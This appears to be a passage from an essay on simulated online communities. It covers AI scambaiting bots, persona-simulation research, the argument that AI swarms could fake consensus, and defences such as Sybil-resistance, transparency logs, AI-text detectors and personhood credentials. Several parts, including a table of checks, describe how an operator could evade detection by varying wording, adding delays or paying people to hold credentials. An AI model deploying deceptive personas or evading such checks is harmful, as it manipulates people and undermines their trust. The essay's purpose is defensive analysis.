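Some players of online shooting games cheat with programs that reveal opponents through walls or aim automatically. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes decoys called "hallucinations", which appear only to players the game's security system has flagged. Each decoy copies the movements of a real player in the same match, so it needs no AI. The server adds the decoy to the data it sends about players' positions, and the cheat program treats it as another opponent.

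When Activision, the game's publisher, is sure that a player is cheating, it distracts them with decoys while it collects data on their software, then bans them. When it only suspects a player, it places a decoy where an honest player couldn't see it, such as inside a wall. Reacting to it reveals that the player is cheating. Cheaters can read about the method, but they don't know which opponents are decoys. Activision tested the decoys against three popular cheating programs, and all three treated them as real players. The progress report doesn't give the number of cheaters the decoys have caught.

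The company abandoned another method, called Quicksand, which slowed cheaters down and sometimes swapped their controls, much like the errorban Atwood described. It worked well in testing, but an opponent moving very slowly could distract honest players. An operator's changes to one person's view are harder to hide when other people can see that person.

Other games have separated cheats from everyone else. TechRadar's *Call of Duty* (2020) reports that the developer of Call of Duty: Warzone announced it would match suspected cheats with each other. Mediatonic, the maker of the party game Fall Guys, did this secretly and called it Cheater Island. Game Informer's *Fall Guys Featured A Cheater Island Before It Was Canned* (2020) says a flagged player could finish the current match but would then, without realising it, meet only other cheats.

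At first, Fall Guys had too few flagged cheaters to fill a match on Cheater Island, its separate queue for them. A match needed at least 40 players, so flagged players watched their characters fall through the air on an endless loading screen, and some reported this as a bug. Some cheaters also avoided the queue, for instance by joining groups of honest friends. According to Game Developer's *Mediatonic's plan to exile Fall Guys cheaters to a cheaters-only queue backfired*, Mediatonic eventually caught enough cheaters to fill a match, but then videos of matches full of cheaters began to appear online. Neither viewers nor Mediatonic could tell whether the videos showed Cheater Island or ordinary matches, and they made the whole game look overrun with cheaters. Mediatonic closed Cheater Island and stopped cheaters from logging in.

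Bots could have filled the empty places, as they do in Fortnite. An operator who relies on real people has to find enough of them to keep the target company and can't stop them from publishing what they see. AI personas avoid both problems, although the target can still publish.

### Bots that keep fraudsters talking

In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI character who sounds like a talkative grandmother, to keep fraudsters away from real customers. Fraudsters who call Daisy think they have found a victim, and she gives them invented bank details and tells them stories about knitting. Virgin Media O2 says one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply in character, and another program speaks it.

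CBS News' *AI grandma fights back against scammers* puts Daisy's longest call at around 40 minutes. Virgin Media O2's *O2's AI Granny Daisy unveils what she's learnt* says Daisy has answered more than 1,000 scam calls and kept scammers on the phone for hundreds of hours. If that means at least 200 hours over about 1,000 calls, the average call lasted at least 12 minutes. These figures measure the fraudsters' wasted time and don't show how many people kept their money.

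Apate.ai, a company that grew out of Macquarie University in Sydney, does similar work on a larger scale. CommBank (2025), an Australian bank that uses the service, says Apate deploys thousands of bots a day to answer calls and texts and pass on what they learn about current scams. Apate's founder says the longest call lasted 54 minutes and the bots take up a total of 600 hours of fraudsters' time a month (Australia's Economic Accelerator, *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*).

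The founder also estimates that the bots prevent more than A$1.7 million in losses a month, based on an average loss of A$2,365. That would mean preventing about 720 scams a month, or one for every 50 minutes of conversation. Fraudsters surely don't succeed that often, so the estimate is probably much too high.

The most detailed results come from email. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system in which ChatGPT, posing as ten different people, wrote to 2,638 known scam addresses over five months. Just under half of the addresses replied. Conversations averaged 10.55 days and 13.4 messages, and one lasted 139 days. Fraudsters quite often revealed details such as the bank accounts they used to receive stolen money, with a disclosure rate of about 32 per cent.

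A person checked every message before the system sent it, and for part of the trial could also edit it, so the results don't show what a fully automatic system would achieve. The conversation was also slow, with thirteen messages in ten days. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that plays the victim in scams where the fraudster spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust. Its personas have to get past "milestones", the steps these fraudsters expect a victim to complete.

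Fraudsters can respond by testing whether a victim is real. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modelled a fraudster who becomes more or less suspicious with each reply. A fraudster who wrongly suspects a real victim loses a payment, while one who trusts a bot may expose a bank account. The basic trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraudster gains G from each real victim and loses L to each bot, and a share ρ of apparent victims are bots. Without any way to tell them apart, the fraud pays only if

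(1 − ρ)G > ρL, or ρ < G / (G + L)

If a victim is worth $1,000 and a lost bank account costs $4,000, the fraud loses money once more than one victim in five is a bot. In the full model, fraudsters can screen their victims, but fraud still becomes unprofitable when bots are common enough. If both sides improve at the same pace, the bots gain the advantage, at least under the paper's main assumptions. The model hasn't been tested on real fraudsters. If it is right, bots would also protect people who never meet one, because fraudsters would mistake some real victims for bots and abandon them.

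### Why these deceptions seem more acceptable

Few people will feel sorry for a fraudster who spends 40 minutes talking to a bot posing as a grandmother, because the fraudster is trying to deceive somebody and the bot may spare a real person a loss. The deception is also limited to the fraud, and the fraudster's friends are still real. The fictional Albert Tallan had only vented his frustration on Reddit, but heaven banning would give him false friends for as long as he stayed, and he might turn to them about matters unrelated to his offence.

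These methods also differ in how much they harm innocent people. An honest player never sees a decoy inside a wall, so a mistaken suspicion does almost no harm, and the decoy helps to correct it. Secret matchmaking is worse, because an honest player placed among cheats suffers the full penalty and can't easily discover why. A bot that answered a genuine call from a hospital could also do harm by blocking the message. Siadati and colleagues reduced the risk of such mistakes by using addresses that had already sent scams, many of them to email accounts set up as traps.

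Call of Duty's makers assure players that these measures can't affect a fight between two honest people, but this depends on the system correctly identifying who is honest. Hitmarker's *Activision patches anti-cheat workaround used to ban innocent Call of Duty players* reports that someone found a way to trick the system into banning innocent players, allegedly by sending them a friend request containing a certain phrase. Activision said this had affected a small number of accounts, which it had restored. These players knew they had lost access, whereas Andy Bowen spent a year unaware that his Reddit posts were hidden.

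### Building the crowd

A full simulation would need personas that remember what has happened, stay in character, disagree naturally, and reply at natural speeds. It would also need convincing imitations of any friends the user already had on the platform, and a version of the platform that only the user could see.

The separate version is the easiest part for a platform to build. A shadow ban in the narrow sense already shows one user a page that nobody else gets, and Donkers and Ziegler gave every participant a private copy of their site. Keeping such a copy up to date with the outside world is harder. For example, if a bridge closed in the user's town, the simulated neighbours would have to post about the traffic.

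AI characters' memory has improved since *Generative Agents* (2023), which introduced characters that record their experiences, look up relevant ones before acting and sometimes draw broader conclusions from them. The researchers interviewed characters in a simulated town called Smallville about their memories and plans, and 100 people compared answers from four versions of the software with answers a person had written. This tested whether a character seemed believable in an interview, which is much easier than staying believable to a friend for a year.

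A crowd also has more chances to make mistakes. Suppose each persona noticeably contradicts itself once in every 1,000 messages and sends the user five messages a day. A single persona would have an 86 per cent chance of getting through a month without a contradiction. Forty personas would send 6,000 messages, and the chance that none of them contradicted itself would be about one in 400. Real people contradict themselves too, so the user might excuse several slips, but an operator would still need far more reliable personas for a community than for one companion.

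Simulations have grown quickly in size. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions a society of more than 10,000 AI agents that researchers used to study universal basic income. *S²-MAS* (2026), published in October, offers 500 million personas. Its population uses household records with 36 fields each, based on real survey data, but these records don't include a person's sense of humour or memory of recent arguments. One person's online community might have only a few hundred active members, so the number of simulated people has not been the main obstacle for some time.

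Disagreement is easier to simulate than SocialAI's flattering replies might suggest. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, describes a simulated platform that Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam filled with users running on GPT-4o. The network became polarized, and a tiny minority of posts got most of the attention. The researchers tried six remedies, including hiding follower counts, but none worked well. Showing posts in chronological order, for example, spread attention more evenly but pushed extreme posts towards the top.

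Real platforms show the same patterns, so the simulation is broadly realistic. But a network can have a realistic distribution of attention even if every post sounds artificial. Törnberg acknowledged that AI users have biases and limitations. Participants in Bouleimen and colleagues' study could tell simulated discussions from real ones somewhat better than chance.

Random delays like the Zurich team's may be enough for one account, but in a community the delays also have to suit each persona. One who claims to work nights as a nurse shouldn't answer at all hours, and two who claim to be married should probably go on holiday together. Software can keep such schedules, but none of these studies tested whether a user would find them convincing.

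### Imitating a particular friend

An operator can give simulated strangers any personality, but a simulated friend has to match someone the user knows. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on simulating specific people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said and asked it to answer further questions as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

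The main measure was how often the model's answers matched the person's on the General Social Survey, which surveys Americans about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later for comparison.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |
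| Model with the person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model with the interview only | 69.4% |
| Model with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Random guessing | 35% |

Descriptions of this research often quote an earlier result, in which the simulated people predicted the real people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the real people repeated them. The current version reaches 92 per cent on that scale. But always choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would score 75 per cent. It is therefore fairer to say that the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency.

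The simulations did worse on behavior. In games where participants chose how to divide or risk real money, simulations given the extra information did no better than those given only demographic details. The simulated people also behaved too rationally. A simulated friend who always makes sensible decisions might seem odd to someone who knows how the real friend handles money.

The simulated people also resembled each other too much, and their opinions followed political lines more closely than real people's do. Interviews and surveys removed roughly half of these distortions. A simulated community built from such personas may therefore have too few members who hold unexpected combinations of opinions.

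Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with an older model in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Accuracy measured how close the two answers were relative to the range of the scale, so if a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answered 6, it counted as 83 per cent accurate. The simulations averaged 74.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for simulations given only demographic details and 62.9 per cent for random answers.

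The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated versions averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the simulations accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The contrast with Park and colleagues' results is probably partly due to the questions. Park's model was given a person's answers to one part of a survey and predicted their answers to other parts, while Peng's had to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations, which often come up in conversations between friends.

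An operator might have a friend's posts and messages instead of interviews. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use people's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires. Many of the predictions were close to the average person's answers, although GPT-4 did somewhat better on some traits. The average error hides this failure, because a model that treats everyone as typical makes only small errors about most people. Its largest errors are about unusual people, so they may be the hardest friends to replace with a simulation.

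None of these studies tested whether someone could tell a simulated friend from the real one in conversation. Surveys may understate what an operator could do, because a platform with years of private messages could copy a friend's spelling, jokes and favourite subjects without predicting their political opinions. But old messages don't cover what happened at dinner last night, so imitating the friend's style wouldn't be enough to answer a question like "Did your sister get home all right?"

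### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) think similar technology could deceive whole populations. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

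The argument starts from the limits of earlier operations run by people. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Human operators were expensive and slow to learn what worked. A swarm of bots could map a community, join it, test many versions of a message and keep going for years. Because its messages would vary, it would also escape detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.

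The central harm Schroeder and colleagues foresee is false consensus, in which a swarm makes one operator's view look like the shared opinion of many separate groups. They also worry about coordinated harassment that drives critics out of public life, false material that enters the training data of future language models, and growing doubt about elections and courts. If people come to distrust everyone online, attention may shift back to celebrities and established institutions.

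They present these harms as conditional, and they expect some trends to counter them, such as greater reliance on trustworthy news outlets. They also think platforms have mixed incentives, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but a platform would lose money if real users left. A platform might therefore keep fake activity at a tolerable level instead of eliminating it.

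The first author and another member of that group have since qualified the argument with other colleagues. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on Africa, especially Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first. Human organisers would supply strategy, credibility and knowledge of local languages and politics, while AI would translate, vary messages and help maintain personas.

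Local internet access also limits whom a swarm can reach. In 2025, about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in 38 countries surveyed. But the people online include many journalists, officials and teachers, who may repeat a false consensus to people offline. By then, any signs that the original posts were artificial may be gone.

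The disagreement is partly about whether earlier campaigns were held back mainly by the cost of writing messages or by a lack of attention. AI largely removes that cost, but a larger supply of messages will help much less if few people pay attention, as the unread posts about American data centres suggest. A simulated community around one person avoids the attention problem, because the operator has already chosen the audience and the target comes willingly. But it requires more local knowledge, since the personas have to know about one person's life as well as a country's politics.

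### Four possible operators

Different operators would have different parts of what a simulation needs.

| Operator | Control over the setting | Knowledge of the target | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Chooses what the target sees and who sees the target's posts | Posts, messages and contacts on the platform | Employees may disclose the scheme |
| An outsider in a private group | Chooses the members and writes their messages | Mostly what the target tells the group | The target's other chats are still real |
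| A state | Controls its own accounts, but needs a platform's help to do more | Possibly official records or surveillance | Needs staff who understand the target's surroundings |
| Someone close to the target | Controls a few fake accounts or a small group | Family history, habits and worries | Can't change the rest of the platform |

Only the platform can hide a user's posts from real people while the user still sees them as published. Other actors have to lead the target into a space they control or add false voices to one they don't. A state that owned a platform or could give it orders could use the platform's powers.

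For financial reasons, an outsider is more likely than the platform to try this. A fraudster may take tens of thousands of dollars from one victim, which would pay for a great deal of attention to that person. A platform typically earns far less from each user, and banning someone is much cheaper than simulating a community around them. A state might spend heavily on one important dissident, but it could usually achieve more by harassing or arresting them.

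Someone close to the target has the smallest budget but the best information. A former partner would know about the sister and the dinner, which a platform could only guess at. The target might also ask this person whether the new friends online seemed genuine. If the person lied, the target would lose one of the most likely ways to discover the deception.

### Contact outside the platform

The hardest obstacle for any operator is the target's contact with friends outside the platform. Suppose a platform hides a woman's posts and writes replies in her friends' names. She meets one of those friends for coffee and thanks him for his kind words about her new job, but he hasn't heard about the job. More convincing replies can't prevent this, because the friend wasn't part of the conversation.

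The risk grows with each friend she meets and each month that passes. Suppose every friend has a 5 per cent chance each month of saying something that exposes the simulation, independently of the others. With k such friends, the chance that it survives for m months is

0.95<sup>km</sup>

If each friend had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the deception in any given month, a deception involving one friend would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting six months. With five friends, the chance would be 21 per cent for six months and 5 per cent for a year. The monthly figure is invented, and people often explain away a strange remark, but even a small risk adds up when several friends can expose the same deception.

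An operator could reduce the risk by simulating only strangers and leaving the user's real friends in place. But those friends would expect to see the user's posts, so the operator couldn't hide the posts from everyone. This makes the simulation easier where people don't know each other, such as on anonymous forums. Even someone with many friends can have an account that none of them look at. Nobody in Bowen's ordinary life had any reason to notice that his Reddit posts were hidden.

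Isolated people are more exposed because they may have nobody elsewhere to ask. They could include people who are housebound, have recently moved to a new country or have quarrelled with their family.

People whose friends are all online may depend on one platform for a busy social life. Keeping in touch through a second service can protect them, provided they knew the friends before the simulation began. If the operator invented the friends, it can also supply their other accounts and phone numbers. Daisy's long calls show that an AI persona can already pass for a person on the phone when the caller expects one.

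## How could a person find out that their community is simulated?

Anyone who suspects that their community is simulated needs evidence that the platform's operator didn't supply. If the operator has invented a user's friends, asking them whether they are real won't help, because the operator writes their answers. A "verified" badge or a reassuring account page is no better, since it also comes from the operator. Computer scientists studied this problem in networks of machines long before language models could hold a conversation, and two of their results apply closely to simulated communities.

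### One party posing as many

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* considers a network in which each computer's only information about the others comes from the messages they send. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five computers so that the file survives if one fails. If one person secretly runs all five, the copies give no protection.

A computer in this network can learn about the others in three ways. It can rely on an authority it trusts, test the others itself, or ask participants it has already accepted. A useful test must involve a task that one party can't do for many identities at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes most of a computer's power. Even then, an attacker with ten times the power of the weakest honest computer can pass as ten computers. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any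 number.

Asking other participants also fails, because one party may control many of them. Suppose a network admits anyone vouched for by five existing members. An attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, one party can always pose as many, except under conditions he thought unrealistic in a large network. For example, everyone would need nearly equal resources, and all identities would have to be tested at once.

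A forum user's natural test is to talk to the other members. This used to be quite a demanding test, because one fraudster couldn't talk on forty telephones at the same time, so forty simultaneous calls would have been good evidence that many people were involved. They no longer show this, because an operator with enough computing power can run forty AI voices. The user can also ask established members to vouch for a newcomer, but that doesn't help if the operator controls the established members too.

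Douceur left direct physical links out of his model because a cable to another machine shows that it is separate. His result therefore doesn't apply to a friend sitting across a table.

### Surrounding one participant

Bitcoin has no central server, so each computer in the network learns about payments from a few others. Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015), in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network*, showed how an attacker could take over all of one computer's connections. The attacker fills the victim's list of known addresses with ones they control. When the victim's computer restarts and picks new connections from the list, they may all lead to the attacker. A merchant cut off this way could see a payment arrive and send the goods, even though the rest of the network had recorded the money going elsewhere.

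At the time, a Bitcoin computer normally opened eight connections to addresses on its list. If the attacker controls a share f of the list and the computer chooses at random, the chance that all eight lead to the attacker is

f<sup>8</sup>

This probability is less than half a per cent if the attacker controls half the list, but 43 per cent if the attacker controls nine-tenths of it. Heilman and colleagues proposed several changes to make such control harder. For example, a computer can keep some of its old connections after a restart, and check that an old address has stopped working before replacing it. Both changes preserve connections the attacker didn't choose.

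One honest connection is usually enough to defeat the attack, because Bitcoin's records take a lot of computing work to produce, and a computer that receives two conflicting histories can check for itself which one took more. People have no such test, so if one old friend says a community is fake and forty members insist it isn't, the user may well believe the forty. A good check should therefore concern a fact that one honest person can settle, such as whether they wrote a particular message.

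### Checks outside the platform

For most people, the connections an operator didn't choose are friends, relatives and colleagues they knew before they joined. A user can phone one of these people on a number they already had and ask them to read out the user's latest post and the replies under it. This is a better test than asking "Have you seen my posts?", since a friend may say yes out of politeness. If the friend sees different replies, or denies having written one that carries their name, something is wrong, though a hacked account could also explain a reply the friend didn't write.

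Viewing the page from a second account can help a user detect a shadow ban, but the account has to be unrelated to the user. An operator can easily link two accounts that share a phone or a home internet connection and show both the same false page.

| Check | What it could expose | How an operator could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or meet an old friend | False messages in that friend's name | Leave real friends alone and invent only strangers |
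| View the page from an unrelated account | Posts hidden from everyone else | Recognise the account as the user's and show it the same page |
| Ask someone elsewhere to read out one post and its replies | A hidden post, or replies that only the user can see | Deliver that post and hide others |
| Ask a member known only online to meet | Members who don't exist | Make excuses, or pay somebody to turn up |

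Several imperfect checks can work well together. If each has a probability p of exposing a simulation that exists, and they are independent, the chance that at least one of k checks exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If the community is simulated and p = 0.3, one check has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, three checks have a 66 per cent chance and five have about an 83 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the chance of a simulation was 1 in 100 should lower it to about 1 in 600 after five checks that find nothing.

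However, several checks can often fail for the same reason. If the user contacts five friends through private messages on the suspect platform, the operator can answer for all of them. Phoning them is better, but it may still reveal nothing if the operator invented only strangers. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator invented only strangers, and that otherwise each call has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the deception. One call would then have a 30 per cent chance of success and five calls would have a 49 per cent chance, but more calls could never raise the chance above 50 per cent. After one or two calls, the user would learn more from a different kind of check, such as asking one of the strangers to meet.

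The formula also fails if the operator delivers some messages. If the operator hides one post in ten, asking five friends about one random post each would expose the filtering only 41 per cent of the time. If it hides only posts about an election, asking about holiday photographs will never expose the filtering. A user is therefore more likely to detect it by asking about posts that an operator would have a reason to hide.

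A frightened person can explain away any reassuring result by imagining a more powerful operator, one that has bribed their friend or tapped their phone. No number of checks can rule this out, so it helps to decide beforehand which result would be reassuring enough to stop checking.

### Making everyone see the same record

Some services make this kind of comparison automatically. Web browsers recognise a genuine website by its certificate, a digital document signed by one of many approved companies. In 2011, an intruder at one of these companies, DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificates, but Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the genuine keys for Google's sites. The attack came to light when a Chrome user in Iran reported a warning. Most other sites had no such protection,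 and their owners couldn't easily notice a false certificate that only the victims saw.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in response, requires certificates to appear in public logs. Major browsers now reject a certificate without signed promises from log operators to include it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, so an attacker can no longer easily show one person a false certificate without leaving a public trace.

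Each log computes a code for every entry, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one short code is left. Changing any entry changes this final code. Anyone who has the final code can confirm that a particular entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. For a log of a million entries, this means checking about 20 intermediate codes.

A dishonest log operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one of them only to the victim. Observers in different places can detect this by comparing fingerprints. Because the operator signs each fingerprint, two different ones for the same stage of the log prove that the operator kept two versions.

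CONIKS, a system proposed in 2015, applies the same idea to encrypted messaging. A messaging company keeps a directory of the keys that people use to encrypt messages to each other. If it gave Alice's friends a false key for her, it could read what they sent her. Under CONIKS, Alice's phone regularly checks her own entry in the directory, and each fingerprint of the directory includes the one before it. To keep up the deception, the company would have to keep showing Alice one history and her friends another, and a single comparison of the two histories could expose it. WhatsApp and Apple have since introduced related systems.

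A discussion site could publish a fingerprint of all its public posts every hour. A user's app could then check that their posts and the replies to them were included in the record. If the site was heaven-banning the user, it would need to keep a separate record for them, with a different fingerprint. The user and a friend could discover this by scanning a code from each other's screens to compare fingerprints, as long as the site's operator didn't make the app they used.

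Personalised feeds make this much harder. Everyone is supposed to see the same certificates, so any difference is suspicious, but two people's feeds often differ for legitimate reasons. The record could include every post without fixing the order in which people see them. This would expose replies that only one user can see and posts that are secretly hidden, but not demotion, because a demoted post would still be in the record. Publishing who saw each post would expose some demotion, but it would also reveal what people read.

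A shared record also can't show that the participants are people. If one operator posts publicly through forty personas, the record will include all their messages. Comparing records with other members is useless in a private group where all of them are fake.

### What software can detect

Most programs that look for simulated crowds need data on many accounts. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), researchers moved from examining single accounts to examining coordination between accounts because sophisticated campaigns mix automated accounts with ones that people run. These programs can look for similar wording and timing, and for phone numbers, devices and internet addresses that several accounts share.

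*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes such a search on a platform for AI agents. It flagged any account that met at least one of four conditions:

- It made more than 847 posts in three months, which was three standard deviations above the average.
- It made three or more posts in a row less than a second apart.
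- Its posts were nearly identical to each other or to those of related accounts.
- It belonged to a group of more than ten accounts that posted in the same thread within five seconds.

The program compared two posts by counting the three-character sequences they shared and dividing by the number that appeared in either. "Good soup" and "good soap" score 5/9, or 0.56, and the program treated anything above 0.8 as a near-copy. It flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts, including 98,504 for rapid posting, 80,960 for similar text and only 27 for synchronised posting. The researchers inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94 per cent of the flags correct. That check doesn't show how many coordinated accounts the program missed, and a careful operator could avoid all four conditions by varying the wording and adding random delays.

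Schroeder and colleagues warn that real supporters of a cause often post in sudden bursts, which makes them hard to tell from a coordinated campaign. *TeleTwin* cites a test in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate against a simulated botnet that used language models.

A simulated community built around one person is even harder to detect. Its forty accounts may be visible to nobody else, so outside researchers can't collect their messages or compare them with another victim's. The target can read the messages but can't see the accounts' IP addresses or devices. The platform can see these, but it may be running the simulation itself. The target also can't easily find out how often accounts in a similar ordinary community reply within a minute or repeat a phrase.

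The target could at least paste the messages into an AI-text detector, and the best detectors are now very accurate on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* that Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The texts in the study averaged 751 words and included essays, news articles and stories. Detectors did worse when AI had only polished a person's writing. On a smaller sample, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised about 77 to 81 per cent of these texts.

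Desai and colleagues also found that when a text was written by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company 98 per cent of the time. A user who found that forty members' long posts all seemed to come from the same company's model would have good reason to be suspicious. But posts that real people polished with the same chatbot might also look alike, and an operator could use several models.

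Most replies in a feed are far shorter than 751 words. Many detectors give each word, or part of a word (called a token), a score for how likely a language model would be to write it, and then average the scores. Averages vary more in short texts, so a threshold that works on long ones can produce many false alarms. Suppose a threshold is z standard deviations above the human average for texts of n<sub>0</sub> tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show that for texts of n tokens, the detector will wrongly flag a share of human writing equal to

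1 − Φ(z√(n/n<sub>0</sub>))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. This assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, will then flag 5 per cent at 100 tokens and 12 per cent at 50.

Setting a separate threshold for each length prevents the extra false alarms, but the detector then misses most short AI texts. At a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, the best of the three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested caught 59 per cent of AI texts at 200 tokens, 22 per cent at 50 and 10.5 per cent at 10. The detectors and the models that wrote the texts were several years old, so these figures may be too low for Pangram or for text from the newest language models.

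Other results on short posts conflict. *CrisisFake* (2026) found that a detector designed for social media flagged 39.0 per cent of AI-written posts about disasters and 37.8 per cent of human ones, hardly better than guessing. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, some of them Reddit posts. With only 200 texts of each kind, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The human texts also came from a public collection that the companies may have used to develop their detectors.

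Checking many short messages together should help, but only if the detector's error rate is known for that kind of writing. One of Janga and Zhan's detectors caught 9.7 per cent of AI texts at a length of 50 tokens. With the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of human news articles but 13.2 per cent of human Wikipedia text. In a set of forty messages, it would therefore flag about four if bots wrote them and about five if people who write like Wikipedia editors did.

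### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Douceur's argument allows for a trusted authority. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that governments or other institutions fill this role by certifying that someone is a real person, without telling websites who that person is. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, based on something AI can't do remotely, such as appearing in person or obtaining a passport.

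To open an account on a forum, the holder of a credential would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum would learn that the person held a valid credential and had not already used it there. The person would have a different pseudonym on every site, so the forum and the issuer couldn't use the credential to link the person's accounts, even if they worked together. Someone banned from the forum couldn't use the same credential to open a new account.

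The largest system of this kind is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A football-sized device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and checks that they have not enrolled before. World says it has verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*). Verified people can now appear with a blue badge on Zoom calls, and Bain Capital and other financial firms are adopting the technology (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). World's foundation raised $52 million in July to expand into services including the dating app Tinder (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

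Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU law requires member states to offer. A person would show their official identity once to an approved issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing them, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A website could check the signature, but the issuer couldn't later recognise the token and learn which site the person had visited. Today's wallets let a person create several pseudonyms with one issuer, so the limit on tokens isn't yet secure.

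In all these systems, the proof goes to the website. If the website is running the simulation, its badges prove nothing, because it can put one beside any name. To protect users from a dishonest operator, the system would have to send each member's proof to the user's own device, which would check the issuer's signature. Each proof would also have to be made in response to a new challenge from that device, so that the operator couldn't reuse one copied from somewhere else. The user would still have to trust the issuer, because a state that both issued credentials and ran the simulation could give one to every persona.

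Requiring credentials also makes it more expensive to create a fake crowd, but the cost may be small when there is only one target. If every account needs a different person's credential, forty personas need forty people. Porcelli points out that a person's limit is the total allowed by all the issuers a site accepts, so if a site accepts two issuers that each allow four identities, five people are enough. He also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If renting a credential cost that much, a botnet of 200,000 accounts would need $5 million, but forty personas would need only $1,000, which a fraudster hoping to steal someone's savings could afford.

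People have rented out their credentials before. Idena, an earlier system, required members to take a test at the same time so that nobody could take it twice. According to research that Porcelli cites, some participants let others use their accounts, sometimes for money, and 23 parties controlled at least about 40 per cent of accounts by May 2022. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would pass the check and hand the account to a bot. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the protection lasts only as long as people can't sell or share their credentials and automated agents can't create them.

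Regularly checking that a credential's holder is still the same person would make renting it out harder, but it may require more personal data. World already has a face check that runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft alternative in which a protected program on a remote server would see the user's raw biometric data and sign the result. A rented credential could still pass occasional checks if its owner was willing to show their face again.

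The privacy objection applies even to well-designed systems. People may say less if they fear that someone could trace their posts. Their writing style can also identify them. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone, so a credential that hides a prolific writer's name can't guarantee their anonymity.

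Credentials could also exclude people. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. If most users have a credential, people may assume that anyone without one is a bot. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online. However, this also lets each person hold several credentials.

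### Who wrote the message, and did it arrive?

Even with a perfect personhood check, a real person can let a language model write all their messages. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of someone who lets an AI agent handle the conversations on their verified dating profile. Porcelli deliberately allows this, and limits only how many identities each person can lend to their programs. A forum could therefore have forty verified members and contain only text written by language models.

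A credential also doesn't prove that the verified person received the user's messages. An operator could verify a thousand real members and still hide one user's posts from them. That user would see genuine badges and conversations, but any replies to their own posts would come from bots.

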